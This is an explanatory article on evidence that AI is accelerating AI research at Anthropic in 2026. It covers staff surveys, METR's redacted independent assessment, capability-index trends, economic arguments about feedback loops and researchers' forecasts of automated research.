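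Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress without good judgement of this kind. Big ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is already very good at such work. In one test, models try to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

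This account describes researchers' daily work reasonably well, but it is less convincing about where the gains come from, since Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency up to 2023 to the move to the Transformer alone. If people still have to come up with the next such idea, automating everything else will bring the idea's benefits sooner but may not help people find it much sooner.

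### Asking staff how much faster they work

In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff in informal Slack polls put the gain from the company's most capable internal model at about 12 times on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

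A 2025 trial by METR showed how badly programmers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. IBM's article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

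Most of the developers in METR's study used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which could do far less alone than the agents of late 2026, so the slowdown it measured no longer applies. METR has since concluded that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. The difference between what the developers felt and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on another staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this judgement on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

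Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain from the code itself. If a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much as before.

Now suppose the researcher still codes for half the day but does so eight times as fast, and code and other work can partly replace each other, as in the ρ = 0 case of the CES formula. Total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the answer depends on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work, which nobody has measured.

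OpenAI asked a better question when it surveyed 101 people in its research division about what they would give up for three months to keep their access to the most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is far below 4 or 12.

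The answers were still guesses, and some people may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none. But to answer this question, they had to compare AI with something whose value they knew, which the productivity polls didn't require. Estimates for skilled staff at leading companies range from 1.7 to 12 times, depending on the company, the date and the question, so we can't use surveys to determine how fast AI itself is improving.

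### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. They did not ask to use the unreleased models.

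METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it split its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team did not fully agree. The most important public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

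METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

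AI mostly helped people do research and could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were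 commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

Whether the speed-up was slightly below or slightly above 2 had practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy defined dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

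METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later stated in its stock-market listing documents that it had crossed the threshold.

### How solid is the doubling?

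The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in turning benchmark results into a trend. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. As with Epoch AI's original index, the shape of the trend depends on the choice of scale.

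The philosopher Toby Ord offered another reading, which Rodriguez considers the strongest objection. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. METR had also seen three newer internal models, whose scores made a lasting change of pace look more plausible. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This may be true, but most of the other reasons are in the redacted part.

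| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Ord's allowance for a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise was only catching up. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals did. Only the first reason would mean that the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

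OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. On its internal version of the capabilities index, its leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI had estimated for the industry since late 2024, even though OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. The two numbers cover different periods and groups of models, so they don't contradict METR. But if AI assistance alone doubles the pace of progress, we would expect a clearer sign of it at OpenAI too.

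Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated relative to a straight trend from 2023 onward, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress for a year or more, and on a chart of scores this looks much like the effect of automated research.

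AECI is also limited to tasks with clear answers. METR thought this might make its estimate too high, since messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also saw reasons the index might be too low. For example, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks had hardly accelerated even as AI began to solve famous open problems.

Counting discoveries is an alternative to using benchmarks. According to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms in August 2026 to see whether language models had sped them up. Such counts avoid the problems with benchmark scales, but someone still has to decide whether one major theorem counts as much as ten minor ones. They also measure AI's effect on research in general, which could differ from its effect on AI development, since mathematicians could be finding proofs twice as fast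 while AI companies found better training methods no faster than before.

The combined evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. METR has seen far more than anyone else outside the company, and its best guess is a doubling, but the public data alone fit a 1.4-fold speed-up about as well.

### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by more than a factor of 2. Training compute is still growing at its old pace, so better software has to supply the whole increase. If software used to supply half of all progress, it now has to advance three times as fast; if it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's part in this.

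Researchers' labour is only one input to better software, alongside experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, raises this estimate slightly, to about 10 times, because ideas have become harder to find. She finds this surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

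The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends on how well labour can replace compute. In the CES formula, making software progress three times as fast takes 9 times the labour if ρ is 0, 12 times if ρ is −0.2 and 22 times if ρ is −0.4. A loose poll on Slack is too imprecise to show which of these cases is right.

Cotra's next point, which matters more for the feedback loop, is that even sustaining a doubled pace of progress requires AI to become more and more useful to researchers. Suppose that research effort used to triple every year, and that this was just enough to triple algorithmic efficiency every year. If efficiency now grows ninefold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the easy ideas also run out twice as fast, so research effort has to grow ninefold a year too. If people and chips still provide only a tripling, AI has to provide another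 tripling every year.

This is a good argument that better models have been helping to make better models. It doesn't show that the process could sustain itself, because the outside inputs have grown as well. At OpenAI, the work agents did each day for each researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days, counting eight hours of continuous operation as one working day. The median researcher's use of agents cost about $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute at Anthropic, but a company can also speed up its research by using more compute to run agents. We don't know how much of the acceleration would remain if the number of chips stopped growing.

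The published data also do not show how much each gain in capability adds to total research effort, which would settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15% per index point, but code counts and task success rates cannot be converted into that unit. AECI scores can show that progress got faster, but two straight lines with a bend in October 2025 fit a single change of pace and the early part of an explosion equally well. METR saw some signs that certain growth rates had risen again recently, but a year of scores from one company is too little to establish that.

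A total can also grow faster because its faster-growing parts have become a larger share of it. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. An index of many skills could speed up in the same way if developers shifted effort towards the skills that improve fastest.

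METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of chips, data or algorithmic ideas, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. At Anthropic, code review had already become a bottleneck because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

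The most direct test of the ladder picture would be to trace how much each model contributed to the next. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. A company can develop several models at the same time, and the public evidence doesn't show whether Model 2 did any important work on Model 3. If it did, generation times at Anthropic have become very short, perhaps a month or two. Otherwise, the three models are closer to members of the same generation.

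### What researchers expect next

Many forecasts have moved to nearer dates. When METR introduced its 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, it wrote that if trends held, agents might take less than a decade to match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Jack Clark gives odds of more than 60% that a more demanding event, AI research in which people no longer take part, will happen by the end of 2028.

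Several researchers now expect faster progress because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that the findings make superintelligence within one or two years much more likely in his view. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

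These changes of mind are informative because the people who made them had committed to slower forecasts. However, they are not independent, since everyone was responding to the same document. The public version of that document also lacks most of its key evidence.

Past forecasts give some reason to take the early dates seriously. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

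Most of what Todd could score, such as test results and company revenue, is weak evidence of whether AI can run research without people. FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, and AI has improved fastest on tasks of this kind. The leaders of AI companies were the only group in Todd's comparison to expect slightly too much, which is a reason to lower Clark's 60% estimate a little.
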